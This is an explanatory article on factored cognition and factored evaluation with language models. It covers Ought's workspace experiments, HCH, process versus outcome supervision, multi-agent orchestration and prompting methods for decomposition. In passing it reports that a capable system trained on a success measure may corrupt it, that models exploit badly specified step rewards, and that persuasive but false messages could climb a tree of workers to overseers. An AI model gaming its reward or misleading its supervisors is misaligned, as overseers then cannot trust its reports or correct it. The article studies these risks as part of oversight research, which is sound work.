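# Factored Cognition and Factored Evaluation with Language Models

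## What does it mean to split reasoning across separate model calls?

Factored cognition means breaking complex thinking into many small, mostly independent subtasks, each done with little context beyond the subtask itself. A person or a language model can do each subtask. The research nonprofit Ought made the idea its main project in 2018, when only people could do most of the subtasks. Engineers are interested in it because they want AI systems to handle jobs too big for one pass, and safety researchers because they want to supervise systems whose work nobody can reliably check unaided.

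In 2019, Ought was compiling a dataset of numerical estimates. One example was the number of cells in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog from Papua New Guinea less than eight millimetres long. The recipe was to find the volume of the frog (A1), find the volume of one of its cells (A2), then compute A1 / A2. Suppose we ask a language model only for the frog's volume and get 30 cubic millimetres. In a separate call, we ask only for the cell's volume and get 3,000 cubic micrometres. (Both figures are made up for illustration.) A cubic millimetre is a billion cubic micrometres, so A1 / A2 gives about ten million cells.

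Each of the two requests is a *model call*, a single request to a language model. The model receives only the text passed to it in that request, which is the call's *context*. Finding each volume is a *subtask*. A *decomposition* is the way the question is split into subtasks, along with the rule for combining their results. Combining the results is called *aggregation*, and here it means dividing one volume by the other. The *orchestrator* determines which calls to make, what text each one receives and what happens to the results. Here it could be a few lines of code, though it can also be a model.

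The obvious alternative is to ask the model the whole question in one call and let it reason at length before it answers. The frog's volume is then still in the context when the model works out the cell's volume, so a mismatch in units is easy to notice. With separate calls, an orchestrator that divided 30 by 3,000 without converting the units would report that a frog has one hundredth of a cell. For a question this small, a single call is probably better.

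### What separation changes

Splitting reasoning across calls most directly reduces the information each call receives. If the person asking has mentioned a hunch that the answer is a billion, a model working in one context can adjust both volume estimates to produce that answer. Two separate calls can't adjust their estimates this way unless the orchestrator passes the hunch along.

Splitting up work also has a more mundane benefit for *agents*, models that work in a loop and use tools such as web search or a code editor. An agent's context fills up as it works, and handing off side tasks slows this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main agent (the orchestrator) can give a side task to a *subagent*, which does the searching and reading in its own context and returns a summary. A subagent usually makes many model calls rather than one, but the same principle of limited context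 applies. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, the engineer Garg (2026) argues that keeping material out of the orchestrator's context is worth more than any gain in speed, though Garg presents this as exploratory work drawn from one incident.

Separation also means that calls exchange information only through messages a person can read. Someone who doubts the figure of 3,000 cubic micrometres can object to that figure alone. Separation does not make the work inside a call easier to inspect, and subagents do a lot of work internally. Anthropic describes the intermediate tool calls and results as staying within the subagent, with only the final message returning to the parent.

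Messages that people can read may still go unread. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of agents, with around 10,000 working at once, solved this famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or piece of a word). A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours to read them all. The agents also produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so unless the messages were very long, most of the text never passed from one agent to another.

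Finally, independent calls can run at the same time, and an orchestrator can repeat one without redoing the rest. For example, it could ask for the volume of the cell five times and take the median. This is a simple form of *ensembling*, which means giving the same subtask to several workers and combining their answers. Ensembling reduces errors that vary from call to call. But if the model is consistently wrong about the size of amphibian cells, the five answers will mostly agree on the wrong number.

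### Producing an answer and judging one

The frog example shows *factored generation*, which splits up the work of producing an answer. *Factored evaluation* splits up the work of judging an answer that someone else has produced.

Ought explained the difference between generation and evaluation with a grammar exercise. In the generation version, a participant is asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and returns a list. In the evaluation version, the participant sees the same question with two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one. The subtasks also differ. To generate the list, an orchestrator might cut a long sentence in half, ask for the nouns in each half and join the results. To evaluate "dog", it might ask whether the word occurs in the sentence, and then whether it is a noun there.

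Ought's early experiments, with human participants, were of the first type. In March 2019 it switched to the second, and it gave four reasons.

One reason was that good answers often already exist. If an expert or a model can produce them, rebuilding that ability out of small pieces wastes effort. Ought particularly wanted to be able to use machine learning systems trained end to end, meaning as a whole and on their results, as long as people could evaluate the output. This reason is stronger now, since models produce a great deal that their users could not.

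Ought also argued that checking is often easier than doing. For example, it is easier to confirm that a filled-in Sudoku grid is right than to solve the puzzle. The Navier–Stokes work is another example. OpenAI reports that the agents took 88 hours to find the proof. A less capable model then took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and verify it. But few questions come with anything like Lean. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) points out that a checker may miss problems when a creative approach is as hard to evaluate as to produce.

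The third reason was that, in practice, subtasks split into further subtasks until the tree for any interestingly complex task became extremely large. One way round this is to let experts summarise whole branches and to expand only the hardest ones. If adversaries choose which branches to expand, and win by finding one where the decomposition fails, the set-up is already close to factored evaluation. But the switch did not solve the problem. The same update from Ought describes an evaluation tree on which 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question.

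The last reason concerns training. Factored generation gives a model demonstrations of good work to copy. If the model can't copy them exactly, the trainer needs to know which deviations are worse, and the demonstrations don't contain that information. Evaluation provides it, because a judgement that one output is better than another can serve as a reward, the score that training tries to raise.

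Ought expected deployed systems to mix the two approaches, and many now do something similar. One agent writes a draft, and a second accepts it or sends it back with comments. Anthropic says this is among the most widely deployed multi-agent patterns. It separates judging from producing, but it is factored evaluation only if the judging is itself divided. In Anthropic's example, the verifier checks a customer reply's facts against the product documentation, its tone against the brand's guidelines, and whether it deals with every issue the customer raised. One call could make all three checks, or each check could have its own call. Anthropic warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond whether the output is good will simply approve it.

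### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought (2022) described a range of ways to train such systems and justify trusting them. At one end is *supervision of outcomes*, in which the trainer adjusts the system according to how good its final results are. At the other is *supervision of process*, in which people judge the steps and trust the result because the steps were the right ones to take. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work for this second kind of reason. They had no run of similar telescopes to go by, but they understood its modules and deployment plan well.

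Most tasks can be supervised by outcome or by process. Another of Ought's examples is an AI adviser for business decisions. Supervising outcomes means rewarding its decisions on trades, product launches and hiring according to the returns that follow. Supervising process means training it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who examines them with the help of AI tools. A system falls between the two if it imitates decisions people approved beforehand but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among options that look equally good.

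The distinction has a simple mathematical form in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that works through rewards. Let *x* be the question, *y* the final answer, *T* the number of reasoning steps and *r*ₜ the score for step *t*. In slightly simplified notation, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two rewards as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

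$$R_{\text{proc}}=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T$$

The outcome reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. It is easy to compute wherever a verifier exists, but a zero doesn't show which step went wrong. The process reward adds up a score for every step, with each step judged in the context of the earlier ones. These scores are more informative but take more work to collect, and a model can learn to exploit them if they are badly specified.

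Ought preferred supervising a system's process to supervising its outcomes, for two reasons. First, outcome data is difficult or impossible to get for decisions that take decades to play out. Second, a sufficiently capable system trained on a measure of success will eventually raise the measure by whatever means is easiest, including corrupting it. Ought acknowledged that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that computer vision and language processing had both abandoned structured systems for that reason.

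Splitting a system into parts does not by itself make it process-based. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the situation, one that predicts the next state and one that estimates value. Ought notes that because training optimised all three together, none of them need correspond to anything a person would recognise. Likewise, if developers train separate model calls jointly on the final result alone, the messages between them may no longer mean what they appear to mean. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted a move towards joint training and away from set-ups that rely on clever prompts.

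The evidence suggests that outcome training works well for getting right answers but less well for getting the steps right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of outcome- and process-based training on a language task, using school mathematics problems. Without an additional scoring model, the two had similar rates of wrong final answers, at 23.5% for the outcome-trained system and 22.3% for the process-trained one. But among solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% of those from the best system trained by reinforcement directly on final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based system.

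The pattern seen in the 2022 models has appeared again in much newer work. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained small open models to pick chess moves and write out their analysis, which a chess engine could check claim by claim. For one model, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the move raised the share of best moves found from 21% to 53%. But the average error in its stated winning chances rose from 0.31 to 0.45, and the share of positions where it chose the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 96% to 72%. When correct intermediate claims were also rewarded, the model played just as well, its average error was 0.22, and it chose its highest-rated move in 98% of positions. Chess is a favorable case because the engine can supply a reference value for a claim about winning chances.

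Still, the two ends of the range overlap more than their definitions suggest. Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models that score each step of a solution, some of them using only labels for whether the final answer was right. The scores from these models agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the labels used in training. Reinforcement learning against such a model cut the rate of flawed solutions to 5.5%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar effect. Its model reads a solution, labels each step as right or wrong and then predicts whether the outcome is correct. Training rewards only the outcome prediction, but the step labels improve too, because checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome. About 3,200 labelled solutions were enough to train a strong step-checker.

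### From a thought experiment to working software

The idea began as a question about people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, with the option of delegating up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. That adds up to 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 assistants too, the second layer adds up to another 2,500 hours. The thought experiment asks which additional questions the reader could then answer, and which they still couldn't answer with any number of layers.

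The scheme is closely tied to the work of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was on Ought's board. His HCH is an idealised, unlimited version of such a tree. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed using the scheme for training. A person picks subquestions, copies of a model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model learns from the result. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces process supervision back through Ought to Christiano, and says a version of it is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

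Language models at the time were far from able to do this work. Ought trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to break down questions like the one about the frog, and its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Claude Code now determines when to call a subagent and writes the subagent's instructions.

The case for delegating work to subagents has changed over time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which dates from the company's Claude 4 models, reports that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. Running subagents and their tools in parallel also cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so part of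 the gain may have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that such systems usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and write summaries for each other.

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many customers to split work less. *Building agents* (2026) reports that in comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions as it needed them frequently beat the design with subagents on quality, and often on cost and speed. These were largely customer-facing products, where a dozen specialists made it hard to keep a consistent voice, so the finding does not contradict the earlier one about wide searches. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a crowded context measurably hurts the work, when several tasks can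 run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. These criteria concern performance, so a team that splits up work to let people check it might reasonably accept a slower and more expensive system.

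## Can hard problems be divided into small, self-contained parts?

A company building an agent can split up the tasks that divide easily and give the rest to a single model. But supervising a very capable AI system by splitting up its thinking requires nearly every important problem to divide into parts that a worker can do quickly without knowing what the whole project is about, because one part that won't divide blocks all the work that depends on it. In 2018, Ought described a model of this kind of work that was precise enough to debate and, to some extent, try out.

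### The workspace model

In Ought's model, each question has its own *workspace*, where one person works on it. That person can write notes on a scratchpad, ask a subquestion or send a reply. Asking a subquestion opens a new workspace, where somebody else has the same options, so the questions form a tree. When the second person replies, the answer appears in the first person's workspace.

A budget keeps the tree finite. Suppose the question is 351 × 5019, an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, and the person at the top may make ten calls to other people. She could ask for 300 × 5019, then 51 × 5019, allowing four calls for each. The replies are 1,505,700 and 255,969, which she adds to get 1,761,669. Each reply also reports how many calls it used, and only those count against her budget.

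Nothing else passes between workspaces. The person who multiplies 300 by 5019 doesn't know that the original number was 351. Each person also has only a short time, such as 15 minutes. Together, these rules stop anyone from developing an understanding of the problem that isn't written down. Ought wanted this because it hoped to record what people did in their workspaces and train machine learning systems to imitate them, which is much easier if each action depends only on what was on the screen.

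If the clock keeps running while a person waits for answers, the entire tree has to finish within the top person's 15 minutes. If the clock stops, the person waiting gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace, with any notes, to someone new when the answers arrived, so several people could work on a single question.

Some questions are also too big to send as plain text. For example, asking why a character in a novel crashed the car would mean including the whole novel in the question. Ought's solution was the *pointer*, a short label that stands for a larger object. A worker can open a pointer to see part of the object, or pass it on unopened. To summarise a book, a worker might read the first few sentences and pass along a pointer to the rest. Agents do much the same when they send each other the name of a file instead of its contents.

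### HCH

With an unlimited budget, the tree becomes HCH. Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. If *H*(*q*; *M*) is the answer Hugh gives to question *q* with the help of machine *M*, then HCH is a machine that satisfies

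$$\text{HCH}(q)=H(q;\text{HCH})\quad\text{for every question } q.$$

Nobody can build this. Christiano offered it as the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment." A buildable version replaces the perfect copies with a program that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same program. Christiano notes that this version can't be more capable than its prediction program, and suspects that it would be less capable.

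The equation doesn't specify Hugh's strategy, and some strategies fail. If he passes every question to the machine unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and none of them does any work. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that Hugh should answer whatever he can and otherwise ask only about smaller pieces. To prove a mathematical conjecture, for example, he might ask for proofs of lemmas A, B and C. The copy who receives A might need three smaller lemmas, and a copy who receives one of those might see a proof straight away. Each copy then returns his proof to whoever asked for it. Copies in different branches of the tree could prove the same useful lemma thousands of times, since they don't communicate with each other.

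If questions don't keep getting smaller, the equation can have more than one solution. Another reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into giving that same answer. A machine that always returned it would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that bad solutions like this could exist, and that someone would have to rule them out.

The same reader asked what a limited version could achieve, with ten levels of people who each have one day and can ask ten questions. Such a tree would involve about 1.1 billion people and about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that, with pointers, it was roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader wasn't convinced, because a day isn't long enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

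### Running a program and finding one

In one sense, the scheme can certainly do anything a computer can. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells and a short table of rules. At each step it reads one cell, looks up the rule, writes a symbol and moves one cell left or right. Any program can run this way. A worker could do a single step without knowing what the program is for. Ought observes that the worker would need to see only the current part of the tape and could use pointers to pass the rest along.

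Ought also showed this in practice with Affable, a prototype that stores people's actions and reuses them when the same situation comes up again. Ought reports that Derek Elkins, the Ought engineer who built it, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. Two small examples, worked through by question and answer, gave the prototype enough stored actions to evaluate every other expression without human help.

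This result shows only that a tree of workers is able to run the right program for a problem. As Ought points out, the workers can still fail to come up with that program through a series of short tasks. Clerks following written rules could do all the calculations in a physics paper, but someone would first have to come up with the ideas behind them.

Ought's main suggestion was to have workers look for a method first. A worker could ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then, in a second subquestion, ask for the result of applying that approach. With a larger budget, workers could put more effort into comparing approaches, or even into deciding how to compare them. But this helps only if the search for an approach is easier to divide than the original problem.

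A problem halfway through a mathematics textbook is the hardest test of whether problems can be divided into small, self-contained parts. A student normally reaches it after solving many easier ones, and has learned concepts and a feel for which moves are likely to work. A worker with 15 minutes can't read the first half of the book, let alone do the exercises. Ought had no clear solution, but tentatively suggested turning the relevant passages into large, explicit structures that represent their meaning, so that workers could later ask whether one statement implies another.

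Ought acknowledged that this resembled "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the earlier attempt to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. Ought hoped to succeed where that attempt had failed because it could accept procedures that took enormous amounts of work. Nobody would have to run them in full if a trained model could learn to imitate their results. In a later note on the same talk, Ought conceded that its examples had been somewhat misleading, because they showed people splitting up particular questions, such as estimates. Problems far beyond the abilities of the people doing the first split would require general algorithms for learning and using concepts, which are harder to get right.

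One critic of HCH argues that learning might be hard to divide because people often find a good subquestion only after trying a bad one and seeing why it was bad. A person who thinks about something for years can repeat this process a huge number of times, but a worker with 15 minutes can do so only a few times. Asking someone else for the perfect next question doesn't help much, because they haven't gone through the process either. This seems right for workers who start from nothing, but it is less clear for workers who inherit good notes, since notes can record which attempts failed and why.

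### What happened when people tried it

Ought wanted to know whether many short-term workers could match one person working for a long time on essentially all important tasks and, if so, whether larger trees could outperform any other systematic way of solving problems. Its first experiments were preliminary even to the first question.

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants worked in a tree of workspaces and generally had 90 seconds for each one. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. The time limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text could enter and leave a workspace, for instance to 400 characters. Its overall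 impression was that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

Another experiment, Relay, used a sequence of players instead of a tree. Ben Goldhaber ran it for Ought from September to November 2018, using Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. One puzzle asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of two or more positive whole numbers. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then passed them to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. Each puzzle would have taken one of these players 20 to 90 minutes alone. In total, 103 volunteer programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

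Some chains worked well. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's code and had the answer after three turns. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and made substantial progress, but one line of the program treated the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Forty-one turns add up to nearly seven hours, far more than a lone player would have expected to need, but each player had at most ten minutes to find the mistake in a complicated program.

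Ought's taxonomy had described the general worry that each worker acts sensibly given what they can see, but a failure goes unnoticed because nobody sees the whole. It suggested a command that turns the entire tree into an object workers can inspect. But workers would have to inspect the tree in small pieces too, so they would already need some of the ability that the inspection was supposed to provide.

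One player recalled spending all ten minutes of a turn reading a ten-page document. The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which the player could write without understanding the rest. Ought found that people needed several turns to learn to make the next player's work easier instead of rushing to find the answer. Writing tests for parts of the program also helped, as did keeping a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start.

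Four solutions from 40 problems is weak evidence about decomposition. An interim count by Ought recorded 281 turns, an average of seven per problem, or about 70 minutes, and 15 problems had fewer than five turns. A programmer working alone might not have finished in the time many relays had, and some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. The experimenters called the project exploratory and didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. They concluded only that relay was probably less efficient on these problems when the players were inexperienced. The chain of 41 is stronger evidence because it had plenty of time in total. Ought didn't pursue Relay further, and in 2019 it turned to experiments on how people judge answers.

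### Would copies of one person do better than a company?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth saw the relay as confirmation that people are bad at dividing up thinking, which he thought office life should already have taught everyone. He made this argument in a 2022 post that he labelled as deliberately one-sided, where he also called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. In his account of the experiment, which came second-hand from a participant, players had about five minutes each (he wasn't sure of the figure), the notes were mostly useless, and eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored them and solved the whole problem. The experimenters' write-up gives ten minutes, describes players building on each other's work, and doesn't mention a lone solver. Both accounts describe people losing time to messy notes.

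Wentworth's argument, which doesn't depend on the relay, is that coordination is scarce, and so are good interfaces, the places where one person's work has to fit another's. For example, a business owner knows what the business needs, and a lawyer knows what a contract can do. Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contract law. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this sort of problem for centuries, but there is still no general solution. Having everyone in the tree try to help isn't enough either, since he thinks most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too.

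He also worries about which messages reach the top. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument is persuasive, each worker above passes it up. Suppose that one worker in 10,000 writes such a message in the ten-level tree that Christiano discussed (the rate is made up). That would produce more than 100,000 of them. Even if no worker has bad intentions, the most persuasive messages will get through, whether or not they are true.

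The researcher Wei Dai replied that HCH might avoid two problems of real institutions. An institution's members have different interests and values, while copies of one person needn't be in conflict in this way. Members are also expensive, so institutions economise on coordinators, but a tree of copies could add more. On the first problem, Wei Dai pointed to economic theories of why large firms exist and where markets fail. These theories assume that people want different things, and without that assumption most of the inefficiencies they describe disappear.

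Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is about information. He had worked at start-ups of around 20 people where nearly everyone was working toward the same goal, and they still had many coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks with friends. Replacing the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus ended most of the negotiation. With the price, each person could see how much their plans would cost everyone else, which they couldn't know from goodwill alone. Wei Dai accepted this but argued that conflicting interests make such prices less reliable, and that costly work matters less if labour is practically free. Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH overall, but mainly objected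 to Wentworth's confidence that evidence from companies settles the matter.

Wentworth conceded that copies have one advantage. Every new employee has to learn how an organisation works, so complicated procedures take more training in total as it grows. A single AI model that fills every role needs to learn a procedure only once, so it can use much more elaborate ones. Wentworth thought that anyone relying on this should test it.

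Wei Dai's reply is convincing about office politics but much less convincing about the 41-player bug, since those players all wanted the program to work. It also does little to answer the argument about persuasive messages. That argument is weakest where workers can check a claim without relying on how convincing it sounds, which is easier in mathematics than in business strategy.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

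Evidence in this dispute can now come from large teams of AI agents running on the same model, not only from companies and volunteers. The most prominent case is the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. According to OpenAI, it divided the work between groups of agents, asking some groups to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

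OpenAI's researchers also changed how they divided the work as it progressed. A group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had this help.

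So people made several of the most important decisions about how to split the work, and a tool combined results across groups. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't say who chose the subtasks inside the winning group, whether some agents directed others, or how much of the argument any one agent had in its context.

The agents didn't have to find an approach from scratch, either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the work relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, which they call layers, into a new solution in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. This required an outside force that wasn't smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. Making the force smooth was still a very hard problem, but it differs from the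 textbook case, in which workers have to build up the concepts themselves.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, suggested that OpenAI may also have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

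The result doesn't test the strong hypothesis that short, isolated tasks are enough for essentially any problem. The 130 billion tokens of output average 13 million for each of 10,000 agents, about a hundred novels' worth of text. The average is 270 messages per agent, or roughly three an hour. These averages are rough, since the number of agents changed and some probably did far more than others. Still, the average agent did far more work than a programmer can do in ten minutes, and wrote far more than fits in a 400-character message. An agent could read the literature, try an idea, see it fail and try another. Ought's rules were designed to prevent this kind of learning.

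It does count against a sweeping version of Wentworth's pessimism, in which large groups coordinate too poorly to do difficult intellectual work. How much it counts depends on what the agents gained by working together, and no one has published a comparison with one agent given the same number of tokens, or with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. One agent may have had the decisive idea while the others tried approaches that failed. In that case, the group helped by searching widely, and the lone solver in Wentworth's story would be a fair comparison.

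A much smaller team also got close. Quanta Magazine reports that by 22 August Buckmaster and Alpöge, using a variety of AI models, had a computer-checked proof about the Euler equations. Their problem was easier than Navier–Stokes, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's large group was unnecessary. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost of the company's effort at several million dollars.

Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, and gives assembly lines as an example. He claims that a safety strategy built on decomposition will eventually require solving a subproblem that nobody can split without losing something crucial, and one success can't refute that. This success also had an unusual safeguard against the persuasive messages he describes, because a false lemma would have failed the check in Lean no matter how many agents believed it.

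Researchers could now test this much more directly by giving the same hard problems to two groups of agents with the same model and the same number of tokens. One group would work under Ought's rules, with a new context for every subtask and a few hundred characters per message, and the other would work without those limits. The problems would need to be ones for which nobody had published a promising strategy.

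## How do language models carry out a decomposition?

Ought's workspaces had rules for passing questions around, but each worker still had to think of good subquestions. When the workers are language models, a person can decide in advance how to split a question, a model can choose the split when prompted, or developers can let a model call itself and perhaps train it to do so well.

### A person writes the split

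In 2022 Ought published the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial on writing programs that combine many model calls. Ought calls these programs recipes. The recipe in the chapter *Recursive amplification* answers a question by answering subquestions first, and those can have subquestions of their own. In simplified form:

```
answer(question, depth):
    notes = []
    if depth > 0:
        subquestions = CALL("Split this into 2-5 subquestions", question)
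        for each q in subquestions (all at once):
            notes.add(q, answer(q, depth - 1))
    return CALL("Answer, using any notes that help", notes, question)
```

At depth 0, the model simply answers. At depth 1, it writes one layer of subquestions and separate calls answer them. Ought's example is "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", which takes seven calls at depth 1:

| Call | What the model receives | What it returns |
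|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question, with the instruction to split it | Five subquestions, such as "What is creatine?" and "How does creatine affect cognition?" |
| 2 to 6 | One subquestion each | A short answer, such as that creatine helps supply energy to muscle cells |
| 7 | The original question and all five subquestions with their answers | The evidence is mixed: some studies find better memory and reaction time, others find no significant effect |

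Calls 2 to 6 don't include the original question, so Ought prompts the model to write subquestions that make sense on their own. For comparison, Ought asked the original question in a single call. The model answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia.

The seven-call answer is more careful, but this is one example, which Ought offers as an illustration, not a test. The recipe doesn't look up any studies, so all the information came from the model. One of the five subquestions only rewords the original question. The extra calls mainly got the model to write down relevant material before it answered, which current reasoning models do within a single call.

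The number of model calls also grows quickly with depth. If every question has five subquestions, depth 2 takes 37 calls and depth 3 takes 187. Ought suggests improvements as exercises, such as including the questions higher in the tree in each call's prompt, asking subquestions one after another so that later ones can depend on earlier answers, and letting the model decide whether to ask more.

A first draft of a recipe often fails, and a developer can use a record of the calls to find where. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought turned this into a method in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). The developer runs a simple recipe on questions with known answers, opens the failures in a viewer that lists every call's input and output, rewrites the step that went wrong, and runs the recipe again.

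One of their tasks was to decide from the report of a medical trial whether the trial used a placebo. In the starting recipe, a small ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph and a language model answered from that paragraph alone. This recipe answered correctly for 71% of 48 trials. All 14 mistakes were on trials that did use a placebo, and each time the ranking model had missed the passage that showed this most clearly. So the team wrote a recipe that asked about the placebo separately for each paragraph and combined the answers. It also listed the groups of patients in each trial and checked whether one looked like a placebo group. Accuracy rose to 98%.

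The team looked through the calls and found that the work on patient groups had contributed almost nothing. A simple search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, so most of the improvement didn't require a language model. The search was much worse than the recipe at describing what the placebo was, getting 10% right compared with 65%, though on only 20 trials.

Extra steps sometimes reduced accuracy. When the task was to report how well participants had stuck to their treatment, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but then pruning the selected paragraphs lowered it to 54%. The best recipe reached 70%.

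This method depends on a developer who has the right answers, which Reppert and colleagues always had. They expected models to eventually take over the developer's job.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* that a fixed decomposition spares the model from planning and lets the developer build in checks for known weaknesses. But it treats every question the same way. A model that chooses its own decomposition can fit it to the question, though it may leave out a necessary step or add a pointless one.

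### The model chooses the split when prompted

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early method, least-to-most prompting. The first prompt gives the model a few examples of problems broken into easier ones, followed by a new problem to break up. The model then solves the easier problems in order, with the earlier answers included in each prompt.

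One of their tests was to join up the last letters of the words in a list. For the list "frog, cell, volume", it would go like this:

1. The model receives the list and breaks it into "frog", then "frog, cell", then "frog, cell, volume".
2. It receives "frog" and returns "g".
3. It receives "frog, cell" and the previous result. The last letter of "cell" is "l", so it returns "gl".
4. It receives "frog, cell, volume" and both previous results. It adds "e" and returns "gle".

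Each call adds one letter, however long the list is. On lists of 12 words, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 74% right with least-to-most prompting and 32% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model sees worked examples and writes out its reasoning in a single call. On lists of four words, the scores were closer, at 94% and 84%. On a test of turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2%.

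The model chose the sublists, but the examples had already shown what kind of split to make. The context also grew from one call to the next, so the calls were much less isolated than Ought's workspaces.

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) separated the calls further in *Decomposed Prompting*. The survey *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) explains that one model writes a short program of subtasks, and separate handlers carry them out. A handler might be a prompt written for one kind of subtask, and many programs can share it. For the list above, the program could split the list into words, send each word in its own call to a handler that returns its last letter, and join the results.

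These methods helped models that had trouble joining 12 letters, but they do much less for current models. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a descendant of least-to-most prompting on three recent reasoning models and five hard benchmarks. The method used about four calls per question and raised accuracy by an average of 0.94 percentage points over a single call, with results ranging from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 4. The average gain was probably small because reasoning models already work through problems in steps before they answer, without being asked to.

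### The model writes code that calls itself

All these prompting methods put the whole problem into the first call, which is impossible if the problem comes with ten million tokens of documents. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) found a way round this in *Recursive Language Models*. Their system, called an RLM, stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's context. It then runs a loop:

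1. The model receives a short description of the variable, including its length and its first few characters.
2. The model writes code. The code can search the text, cut it up, or send any piece of it to a new model call and store the reply in another variable.
3. Python runs the code. The model sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
4. The loop repeats until the code stores a value under the name `Final`, which becomes the answer.

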